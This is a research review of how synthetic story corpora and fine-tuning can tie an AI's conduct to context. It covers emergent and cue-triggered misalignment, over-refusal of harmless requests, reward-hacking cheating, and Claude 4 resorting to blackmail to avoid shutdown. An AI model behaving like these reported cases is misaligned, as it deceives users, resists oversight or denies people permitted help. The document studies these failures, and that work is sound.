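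Suppose a developer using these lists rejected every seed that combined one of the three principles with an era before the present day. Of the roughly 2,070 stories the program would otherwise have produced for the medical principle, only the 370 or so set in the present or future would remain. Caution about medical advice would then appear only in stories set in the present or future, even though the developer meant the rule only to keep stories plausible.

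In this case the link is fairly harmless because deployment is modern too. A link in the other direction would do more harm. For example, a developer might decide that refusing power suits royal courts but makes no sense in a parcel depot, and reject every seed that pairs the two. But the depot is much closer to where the model will work, and an agent there might one day receive more permissions than it needs.

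Filters on finished drafts are harder to notice because nobody has to write down a rule about context. A corpus might have two genres, space opera and pastoral, and two principles, accepting shutdown and keeping a confidence. The writer model produces 1,000 drafts for each combination, so genre and principle start out independent. A judge model then scores every draft for how clearly the AI follows its principle. Shutdown scenes in space opera score well, perhaps because the scene is familiar and the captain explicitly orders the ship's computer offline. In the pastoral stories, a farmer stops the mill for the winter, and the judge often can't tell whether the machine has accepted the shutdown.

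| Principle shown | Space opera drafts kept | Pastoral drafts kept | Share of kept stories that are space opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepts shutdown | 900 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,200 (75%) |
| AI keeps a confidence | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,600 (50%) |

After filtering, three quarters of the shutdown stories are space opera, and 53% of the space opera stories show an AI accepting shutdown, compared with 27% of the pastoral stories. Every story in the final corpus is a good example of its principle, so reading a sample of them would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to compare how many drafts the filter removed for each combination of genre and principle.

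The figures are invented, but the process is similar to what happens when thriller writers discard drafts with dull, well-behaved AIs and are left with mostly sinister ones. A filter can have this effect without being designed to favour any genre, if it detects some principles more easily in some settings than in others.

One of the rewriting instructions from Kutasov and colleagues could work this way. Claude was told to be especially critical of detailed claims about people, places and events, because a model might later repeat invented ones as fact. A story set in a real city contains more of these details than one set on an imaginary spaceship, so the instruction could make realistic stories vaguer. Another instruction, that documents not be too outlandish or fantastical, favours realistic stories. Finding out which instruction had the larger effect would require counting the settings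 before and after rewriting.

### Chance in small cells

Even with tidy lists, separate draws and no filter, some combinations come up more often than others by chance. If a corpus has two equally common principles and eight diaries set in the 1920s, the probability that at least seven of the diaries show the same principle is 18/256, or about 7%. In a corpus with 500 such groups of eight stories, about 35 would show a strong link between context and principle by chance alone.

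The XXF corpus has few stories for many combinations of attributes. Each pair of principle and era occurs in 6.8 stories on average, usually between two and twelve, and about 20 of the 17,632 possible pairs would have no story. If form is included, about 65% of the combinations of era, form and principle would have none.

These chance links largely cancel out in broader categories. For any given principle, the share of stories set in the present or future would rarely differ from 18% by more than two percentage points. Chance links would mislead a model only if it learned hundreds of small exceptions that point in different directions, whereas a biased filter shifts a whole genre in one direction. Chance is therefore probably the least dangerous of these mechanisms in a corpus of 40,000 stories. It matters more in a corpus of a few hundred, and for any principle that rarely appears. A developer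 can also remove it by assigning combinations in fixed numbers instead of drawing them at random.

### What the writer model adds

The precautions so far apply to the seed, but the model is trained only on the story. Even when the seed's attributes are drawn independently, the writer model chooses everything the seed did not specify, such as whether the story has a villain. P(villain | principle) can differ greatly between principles, and a villain is as much a part of the story's context as the era is.

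*Special Persona Training* reports this problem in the XXF corpus. It was hard to get models to write stories about opposing racism or minimising existential risk, because each principle has an obvious antagonist. Stories about the first kept featuring a very racist man, and stories about the second kept featuring "Doctor Apocalypse". The paper says the team got around this some of the time but gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is still clear enough how the principle shapes the plot, since a story about preventing a catastrophe needs a catastrophe to prevent and usually someone causing it.

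For example, suppose a corpus is written from 1,000 seeds about preventing catastrophe and 1,000 about politeness, with era, form and tone drawn independently of the principle. If the writing step adds a villain to 80% of the catastrophe stories and 10% of the politeness stories, the corpus contains 900 stories with villains, and 800 of them (89%) are about catastrophe. Restraint when facing a large threat then appears mainly in melodrama. Quieter dangers, such as a spreadsheet error that would cut off a town's water, rarely appear.

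Some XXF seeds also contradict themselves, so the writer model has to drop something. One principle is that XXFs do not seek to build personal relationships, yet one of the roles is "loyal friend through changing times". Another principle requires XXFs to represent themselves accurately as artificial, but the prompt forbids mentioning artificial intelligence and calls for their nature to be left ambiguous. If the writer model usually favours the role, the principle about relationships will be weakest in stories about friendship, where it matters most. Similarly, a requested tone could be weakest in stories whose plots don't suit it. In the SimpleStories test, a judge recovered the requested style from only about one story in seven, so a seed is at best weak evidence of what the finished text is like.

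Several studies of machine-written fiction help to show how strong a writer model's habits are, though none of them measures how AI characters behave. The most direct evidence on genre comes from *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which collected 4,400 stories by eight language models in four genres. A classifier labelled each protagonist on eight pairs of opposed qualities, such as stylised (idealised, exaggerated or drawn to a conventional pattern) or natural, and simple or complex. Protagonists in domestic stories were hardly ever stylised. Those in science fiction and fantasy were the most likely to be stylised and to stand for an abstract idea, and only 59% of them reached a clear resolution. In romances, nearly all the protagonists were consistent, fully drawn and open about their motives.

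If these habits extend to AI characters, a seeded corpus could show the same principle very differently depending on genre. A domestic story might present honesty as ordinary behaviour for a believable household assistant, while a science fiction story might present it as the mark of an idealised machine. A model could learn from the science fiction story that only legendary machines are this honest.

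The study is limited as evidence for this. Brei and colleagues derived their writing prompts from human stories in each genre, so the differences may come partly from the plots rather than the genre labels the models also received. The categories are matters of judgement, and human annotators agreed on them only moderately. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, and all except GPT-4o-mini were open.

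Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, tested a stronger writer model, GPT-5, and found that it also followed genre conventions. He had it write opening chapters of literary, science fiction and mystery novels, then scored how similar the texts were, with 1 meaning identical. Chapters in each genre most resembled human novels in the same genre. With a one-line prompt asking for a first chapter, the literary chapters had an average similarity of 0.682, compared with 0.635 for human prize-nominated novels. With a longer prompt that included a planning step and an imaginary author's biography, the average fell to 0.580.

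This suggests that a detailed seed can move a writer model far from its default story, although Wilkens did not test which part of the longer prompt was responsible. Chapters that shared a biography had a similarity of 0.71, higher than that of chapters from the one-line prompt, so a hundred-word biography evidently determines a good deal that it does not state. The same would hold for a seed value such as "Weimar Berlin" in a story corpus, and a developer who links that value to a principle would also link all of its unstated details to the principle.

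Other seed values may have no effect. For some of the literary chapters, Wilkens told GPT-5 to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016. The average similarity was 0.580 within the dated chapters, 0.581 within the undated ones and 0.580 between the two groups. Human literary fiction also barely changed over those years, which may explain the lack of difference. A seed that distinguishes the 1920s from the far future should have more effect. Still, a seed table with stories spread evenly across twelve years doesn't show that the stories have twelve different contexts.

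When a prompt leaves the genre open, the genre can depend on which model writes the story. *StoryCoder* (2026) recast programming problems as narratives and let models choose the genres. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended towards variants of "Mathematical Mystery", while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini tended towards "Fantasy Adventure" and similar genres. Recast programming problems are unusual fiction, so the specific genres matter less than the difference between models. Given identical prompts, one writer model could produce a corpus that leans towards mysteries and another a corpus that leans towards quests.

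Plot habits are harder to demonstrate. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that language models writing Chinese web fiction repeat the same arrangements of events and end in stereotyped ways. They adapted Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folktales as sequences of standard plot events into a list of 34 events for modern web novels. They attribute the repetition to models not understanding what these events are for. When they asked seven models to identify the events in passages written by people, the best two reached an accuracy of only 0.364. This shows that the models are poor at applying a new system of labels, but it doesn't establish why their plots repeat, since a novelist might fail the same test.

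The character the writer model plays may matter too. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, collected fables by language models about AI and people. They argue that the view of the relationship between the two depends on the persona a model simulates as well as on the model. Their chief example is Sydney, the erratic persona that emerged by accident in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In the story prompt used by Kutasov and colleagues, the base model writes as a Claude that has already absorbed its constitution. This should favour well-behaved AIs, but it also means that every story in that batch has the same imagined author, with the same literary tastes.

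Developers correct the habits they notice. The drafting prompt in the fan-out pipeline forbids seven names that come up too often in machine-written text, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. Repeated names can be found by counting words, but links between setting and conduct are harder to find. Someone has to label both in each finished story and count how often each pairing occurs to discover, for example, that machines in pastoral stories never face shutdown, or that machines in thrillers are honest only when a villain is present.

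## Context-conditional personas in fine-tuned models

A correlation between a story's setting and the AI's behaviour matters only if a model trained on the corpus learns it. The best evidence that models learn such correlations comes from fine-tuned chat models, some of which adopt a different persona when a prompt resembles one part of their training data.

A *context-conditional persona* is a character that a model adopts only when the prompt contains certain contextual cues. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Under this account, training might produce a single Assistant for every prompt, or it might produce one for most prompts and another for prompts about, say, the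 sea, which a developer would miss without testing prompts on that topic.

### Tact, requested roles and second characters

Most differences in how a model behaves between contexts are harmless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls for values that keep the model safe and beneficial "across all circumstances", and for judgment that the model can apply contextually. An assistant with such values might adapt its manner to the listener while keeping the same character, for example by telling a grieving customer gently, and a lawyer in one line, that the deadline for a claim has passed.

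To test whether a model is being tactful or has a second persona, one can change the incidental context while keeping every fact that bears on what the AI ought to do the same. If only the model's manner changes, it is being tactful. If it admits in a plain email that the deadline has passed but conceals this when the customer's message reads like a detective story, its honesty depends on the style of the message.

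A role played on request needs other tests, because the user may want convincing lies. The simplest is to delete the request and keep the rest of the context. If the model still plays the villain, it is not doing so because it was asked. Another test is to interrupt with a sincere question, which an assistant that is only playing a part will answer honestly. A third is to give the same prompt to the model from before fine-tuning. If that model misbehaves just as much, the prompt brings out behaviour that the fine-tuning did not create.

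A persona is also broader than a habit. A model that refuses every question containing the word "invoice" has an odd habit, but its honesty and concern for the user may be unchanged. To find out whether a cue triggers a whole persona, researchers have to keep the cue in place and ask the model about unrelated things.

### Bad behaviour that appears only on cue

The clearest cases come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. One interpretation is that the training changed the Assistant's character, because a character who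 secretly sabotages code is probably bad in other ways too.

Many groups have since reported the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compiles 49 fine-tuning datasets in 19 domains from this and closely related research, 41 of them reported to cause emergent misalignment. Such a list is poor evidence of how often researchers looked for the effect and did not find it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the responses in the data differed in length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

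When Betley's group reworded their test questions to evoke programming, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then asked whether the usual remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only hide it until such cues appear.

One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. To test this, researchers had GPT-4.1 write recipes for 3,000 fish dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe, so fish perfectly predicted bad conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in a general version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

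No mixture produced misaligned answers to the general questions, but the sea versions did produce some. The rates below are for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes, on three questions that Dubiński and colleagues chose to show.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, general version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom on a trip | 0% (road trip) | 8.7% (fishing trip) |
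| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| A dinner party for historical figures | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |

The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer relying on the usual checks would have approved it.

The rates are low, and a fishing trip may give a model more chances to offer dangerous advice than a road trip. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, after narrow fine-tuning, models generally gave more misaligned answers to prompts that a judge model had rated as more susceptible. The insecure code is therefore the better test, because its cue contains nothing dangerous. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and asked the models the same eight general questions. In half the tests, they added a *system prompt*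 (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a string in the programming language Python.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o without the coding prompt | GPT-4o with it | GPT-4.1 without the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

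GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. Even a fine-tuning mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misbehaviour when the cue was present. The questions were about wishes, boredom and money, and the bad answers ranged well beyond code, so the behaviour is closer to a second character than to a habit. It also passes the test for requested roles, because a formatting instruction is not a request to play a villain. Mai and Kaczér later reproduced the pattern with cues based on the subject of the conversation.

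Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can improve a model's predictions either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by tying its behaviour to features such as code templates. Good examples from other contexts counteract the general change but don't train the model how to behave when the template appears.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. This was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, but the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The gap between contexts was larger in a more realistic setting. In a 2025 study discussed by Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training in a chat format to models that had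 learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds a system prompt during training that gives a reason for the bad behaviour. When the training prompt called the model a malicious, evil assistant, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code but mostly behaved well without that phrase in the prompt. However, it misbehaved again under system prompts that called for truthfulness. Those prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so the prompts alone did not cause the bad answers.

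It can be hard to guess which cues will trigger a trained persona. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 examples to answer personal questions as Hitler would, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models called themselves Hitler nearly every time they were given that prompt. Some also did so when told to be funny while roleplaying, and even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the instruction to be funny. Some of the models evidently responded to the form of the prompt and disregarded its meaning.

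Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, which they call a toy setting. They also chose links much stronger than most corpora would contain.

### Desirable habits tied to surface features

Models can learn to link context and conduct without bad training data. Murray and colleagues, who had found that elaborate wording could make Tülu 3 produce computer code, looked for similar failures in commercial models. They searched for desirable behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests or correcting a user's mistake, that appeared in inappropriate contexts.

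Their search tool, SURF, works with *attributes*, here meaning short descriptions of a prompt such as "the query is in Russian". It needs no access to the inside of the model. A run goes through these steps:

1. A researcher describes the failure to look for, such as refusing a harmless request.
2. SURF draws up to five attributes at random from a long list, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It does this about 360 times per round.
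3. The tested model answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. SURF stores the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the summed scores of the stored prompts that contain it.
5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

If "mentions an invoice" occurs in stored prompts that scored 90 and 80, its weight is 170. An attribute found only in one prompt that scored 60 has a weight of 60, so the next round draws the invoice attribute almost three times as often. The scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of the 75 final prompts that produced a real failure.

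| Model | Unneeded code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These figures measure how well a search for failures succeeded, not how often models fail in ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. However, the failures did not depend only on exact wording. When Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts in twenty ways, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent for most behaviours.

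Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary PHP function, apparently because the request contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". When asked whether 2+5=7, Haiku 4.5 always answered "no" to one phrasing, but never when the question began "Is it true that". The model could do the arithmetic, and in a similar case it denied that 5+8 was 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

A second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to training data when the data is public. A language model first lists ten attributes for each training prompt and each training response, and TURF groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. Given a failure, TURF identifies which attributes made the response wrong and finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then counts how many of the corresponding prompts belong to each cluster. The likely trigger is the attribute of the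 failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count. For Tülu 3's unwanted code, the cluster for formal and elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000.

Such a count is still only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. In every experiment that reduced Tülu 3's false denials about inventors, the models still rejected more than 90% of the claims that were actually false, so weakening the wrong link did not remove the behaviour the developers wanted. Removing the rest of the dataset used to teach pushback also reduced false denials, which shows that the data for one habit can affect another.

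In a simpler case, over 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples posed maths problems in two labelled parts, and 93% of the answers to these problems ended with a phrase expressing hope that the answer was correct. Models trained on versions of the data without that phrase never used it, while those trained on mixtures used it more or less often depending on the mixture. If conduct in stories works the same way, a partial link between genre and integrity would produce a partial difference in behaviour, and even a small imbalance in the data could have some effect.

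Later training did not reliably remove these habits. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of Tülu 3's training, strengthened some and weakened others in ways Murray and colleagues could not predict. The habits also appeared in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. However, Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures that SURF found in Claude models, and even unrelated conversation before a question about an invention lowered Tülu 3's rate of false denials. A cue in a long prompt may therefore have less effect than the same cue alone.

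These are mostly habits when judged by breadth, since nobody showed that Sonnet 4.5 became less honest about other matters after reading the word "invoice".

### Good conduct carried into the wrong context

Training can also teach a model to ignore context that should matter. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on examples in which the conduct was appropriate and then tested them where the same conduct would be wrong. They did this for three pairs of contexts:

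- Selecting animals by sex is normal in breeding, but selecting people by sex for a job or a mentoring scheme is discrimination.
- A researcher should usually keep raw data and share it, while the maker of a phone app needs consent before it keeps what users do.
- A vivid account of a boxer's winning combination is accurate reporting, but it is bad guidance for a teacher whose pupils are fighting.

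OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each pair. Bakman and colleagues removed the few training examples that a judge model rated as misaligned, then fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
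| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

The models' behaviour changed little outside the matching subject. No model gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The models had therefore not acquired a bad character, and a general test of character would have missed the problem.

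There are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat. The test questions reused the structure and vocabulary of the training questions, and another model then made them harder. The judge was also strict. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B advised keeping raw sound recordings from a smart thermostat but added that the archive should remain under the homeowner's control. The judge gave this answer 78 out of 100 for misalignment, above the threshold of 70, although a reader might consider it merely careless. Fine-tuning also made the sample answers much shorter, which left less room for caveats. But models trained on one subject mostly did not get much worse on the others, so shorter answers alone can't explain the increases.

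Bakman and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal representations. Before fine-tuning, a model already represented a test question similarly to the training questions, and fine-tuning then shifted both representations in a similar direction. When the researchers added the training questions' average shift to the original model as it processed test questions, it gave misaligned answers without being fine-tuned. Reducing the resemblance during training lowered misalignment in most settings. Shared vocabulary explained only part of the effect, because rewording the questions lowered misalignment rates but did not return them to their original level.

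The effect also appeared in data that nobody designed to cause it. Dolly, a public instruction dataset, contains questions such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Training on 391 such questions made models more willing to say which group of job applicants to avoid than training on 391 random questions from the same dataset did.

General safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training data four to one. Adding safety examples from the affected context to the 1,000 training examples returned the models to roughly their original rates, and 10 to 50 were enough, depending on the subject and model. However, it is difficult to know which context needs these examples.

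A corpus of stories about integrity could cause the same confusion. In a hypothetical example, many stories might praise a village automaton for reading the mill's accounts aloud so that nobody can cheat. A model trained on them might reveal employees' salaries when working in a payroll department, because it treats openness as honest there too. A developer who worries only that the model will show integrity just in story-like settings could miss this opposite failure, in which the model repeats the stories' conduct where the facts that justified it are absent.

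### Good conduct that spreads

The most favourable evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They wrote realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. A second model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

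The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Statistically significant changes included 30 improvements and 3 declines. One evaluation measured deception in tool use, which the added data did not directly train.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that good conduct learned in one domain spread to others that looked quite different. When they limited the added conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects, it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, against 0.136 for the comparison model. A model whose added data excluded health and science also improved on health evaluations.

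Part of the gain came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. A control that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, so the gain depended on the reward for good conduct.

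This differs from the fish recipes, where training in one context affected only that context. The difference is probably that the recipe mixtures paired bad conduct with fish and good conduct with everything else, so noticing fish improved the model's predictions. The health conversations had no such contrast, since the remaining 95% of the data was ordinary training that did not reward bad conduct elsewhere. Insecure code follows the same pattern. Training on it alone changes GPT-4o's general conduct, but when it is mixed with good conversations, the bad conduct appears mostly when the coding cue is present. Neither group tested this explanation directly, and reinforcement learning may spread conduct more widely than imitation does for other reasons.

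The OpenAI result is also compatible with a smaller dependence on context. The average improvement outside health could be smaller than the improvement within it, and evaluations not designed to test particular cues could miss the failures that Dubiński and colleagues found by looking for them.

### From bad behaviour in chats to good behaviour in stories

If contrast ties conduct to context, a seeded corpus is at greater risk than the health conversations were, because its good AIs join a training mixture that already contains many bad ones, and the two groups differ in genre and style. The explanation from Dubiński and colleagues also applies to good conduct, since cues that predict kind AIs improve text prediction as much as cues that predict cruel ones. The refusals that SURF found were good behaviour in inappropriate contexts. In MacDiarmid's study, the closest case to integrity learned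 in a single setting, safety training in chats improved conduct much more in chats than in agentic work. Those models had already learned to cheat before the safety training, though, and a developer seeding stories would hope that theirs had not.

A story's genre might limit what a model learns from good conduct in fiction, a difficulty that chat data lacks. An inoculation prompt has a similar effect on bad conduct, because it gives the model a local explanation for that conduct, so training changes the model's general character less. Readers expect a machine in a gentle fable to be honest, so they learn little about other machines from its honesty, and a model could draw the same limited conclusion. This is an argument by analogy, with no experimental support.

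Good behaviour that appears only with a cue does less damage than bad behaviour that appears only with a cue. When asked about the sea, the fish model behaves worse than it did before training. A model that has learned to be honest only in fables behaves elsewhere as the rest of its training taught it to, which for most requests to a modern assistant means decently, so the developer loses a benefit without creating a new danger. The loss matters most in situations that the rest of training barely covers, such as the shutdown scenario in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail.

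Stories also usually differ from the fish recipes in ways that should weaken the link. In a varied corpus, no single feature predicts conduct perfectly, and Tülu 3's closing phrase suggests that weaker links have weaker effects. Stories can also state why a character acted as it did. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, and misalignment under that prompt fell from 6.3% to 3.1% when the training data included the written reasoning behind the answers. That reasoning explained bad answers as part of a game, so it is only loosely comparable to a character's reasons for being honest. Finally, chat training comes after the stories and may blur what they taught, as 10,000 ordinary conversations blurred what the insecure code had taught.

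The difference in format is harder to judge. Stories, unlike chats, work only if the model connects their characters with the Assistant. If that connection is weak, the model would learn less about integrity, and any dependence on genre would also be weaker. The connection may also be strongest when a prompt reads like a story, and narrative form would then be the most important cue. Varying the era, tone and narrator of every story does not remove that cue, because all the stories share it and few prompts at work do.

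## What models trained on AI stories do outside the stories

Several groups have trained models on documents about well-behaved AIs and then tested them on other material, such as multiple-choice dilemmas, ordinary chats and simulated office work. In most of these studies, the training has a strong effect on tests that resemble the documents and a weaker effect elsewhere. Models that linked good conduct to a certain kind of story would show this pattern, but so would models with other limitations.

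### From documents to test questions

Tice and colleagues built their test by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a set of texts about AI safety and having it write 4,174 short dilemmas. Each one offers an AI a good action and a bad action, and the bad one would help the AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it copy itself to an outside server. Claude based 2,671 of the dilemmas on essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts, and the rest on a textbook.

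For each article question, language models then wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar position chose well and 2,780 in which it chose badly. The documents were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the lesson carried over to new dilemmas.

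The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The post-training figures come from tests with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
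| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AIs | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Web text plus documents about good AIs | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The good behaviour in the documents about AIs carried over to the model's own choices, reducing bad ones by about four fifths on the article questions and by slightly more on the textbook questions. Post-training on about two million conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, narrowed the gap between this model and the one trained on ordinary text to 24 percentage points on both sets of questions.

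This is only weak evidence against context dependence, because the two sets of questions were much alike, though they came from different sources. Both gave an AI a dilemma about a topic such as deception, shutdown or power, with two options to choose from. A model that had learned "AIs behave well in AI safety dilemmas" would score as high as one that had learned "AIs behave well".

The documents hardly changed the models' scores on five broad personality traits, and Tice's group concluded that the effect on general personality may be fairly narrow. The documents also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad medical or financial advice.

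OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses the same documents with a stronger model and more varied tests. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad AIs. A third copy skipped this step. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

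On the multiple-choice questions from Tice's group, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In seven chat tests, the copy trained on good AIs and the copy trained on bad AIs mostly scored about the same. The three copies did not differ significantly on average in the agent tests, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Among these tests, the copy trained on good AIs did best on the two covering collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document.

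Only two of the seven chat tests showed a clear difference between the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs. The bad-AI copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, and the good-AI copy did better on a blackmail scenario. The blackmail scenario is probably the most story-like of the seven tests, and it is close to the one that Claude 4 may have taken for the opening of a drama. A model that had learned to behave well only in AI dramas might therefore do better on it. But one favourable result among seven is weak evidence, and there was no such difference on a test about removing safety oversight, which is close to the subject of the documents.

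### Training on fiction alone

Fiction was only part of the mixture in both of those studies. Experiments that isolate stories have produced conflicting results.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then on generic chat transcripts. They compared it with a model trained only on the transcripts. The tests were *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though none of the stories targeted these situations.

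In a later experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a larger set of documents about the constitution. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and a narrator described how the AI set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct in the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A large mixture of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They don't know which features of the stories were responsible, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

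Tice's group used far more fiction but had much less success. They tried two collections whose sizes and descriptions match Aaron's novels and part of his XXF corpus, and their paper also thanks his project for supplying stories. The table compares these collections with the stories used for Claude.

| Stories | Tokens | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AIs that follow the constitution | 14 million | Agent honeypots | Significantly less misconduct |
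| AIs with healthy psychological habits, added to constitution documents | 30 million | Agent honeypots | Misconduct lower by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 |
| Helpful beings named by a special token | 346 million | Two-option questions | Much weaker than documents matched to the questions |
| Public-domain plots with an AI companion added | 881 million | Two-option questions | Much weaker than documents matched to the questions |

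Tice's group call their story results negative, but in *Special Persona Training*, Aaron describes what seems to be the same test of the XXF stories as mildly positive. He tentatively adds that the stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive text stating that angelic beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He attributes this to the stories not being nearly repetitive enough for training a model, though they were already too repetitive for human readers.

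The two conclusions are compatible. When the prompt identified the story-trained model as the special token, it chose bad actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. But even this comparison overstates the effect of the stories, because filters had also removed most discussion of AI from the rest of the story-trained model's data, and filtering alone lowered the rate of bad actions considerably.

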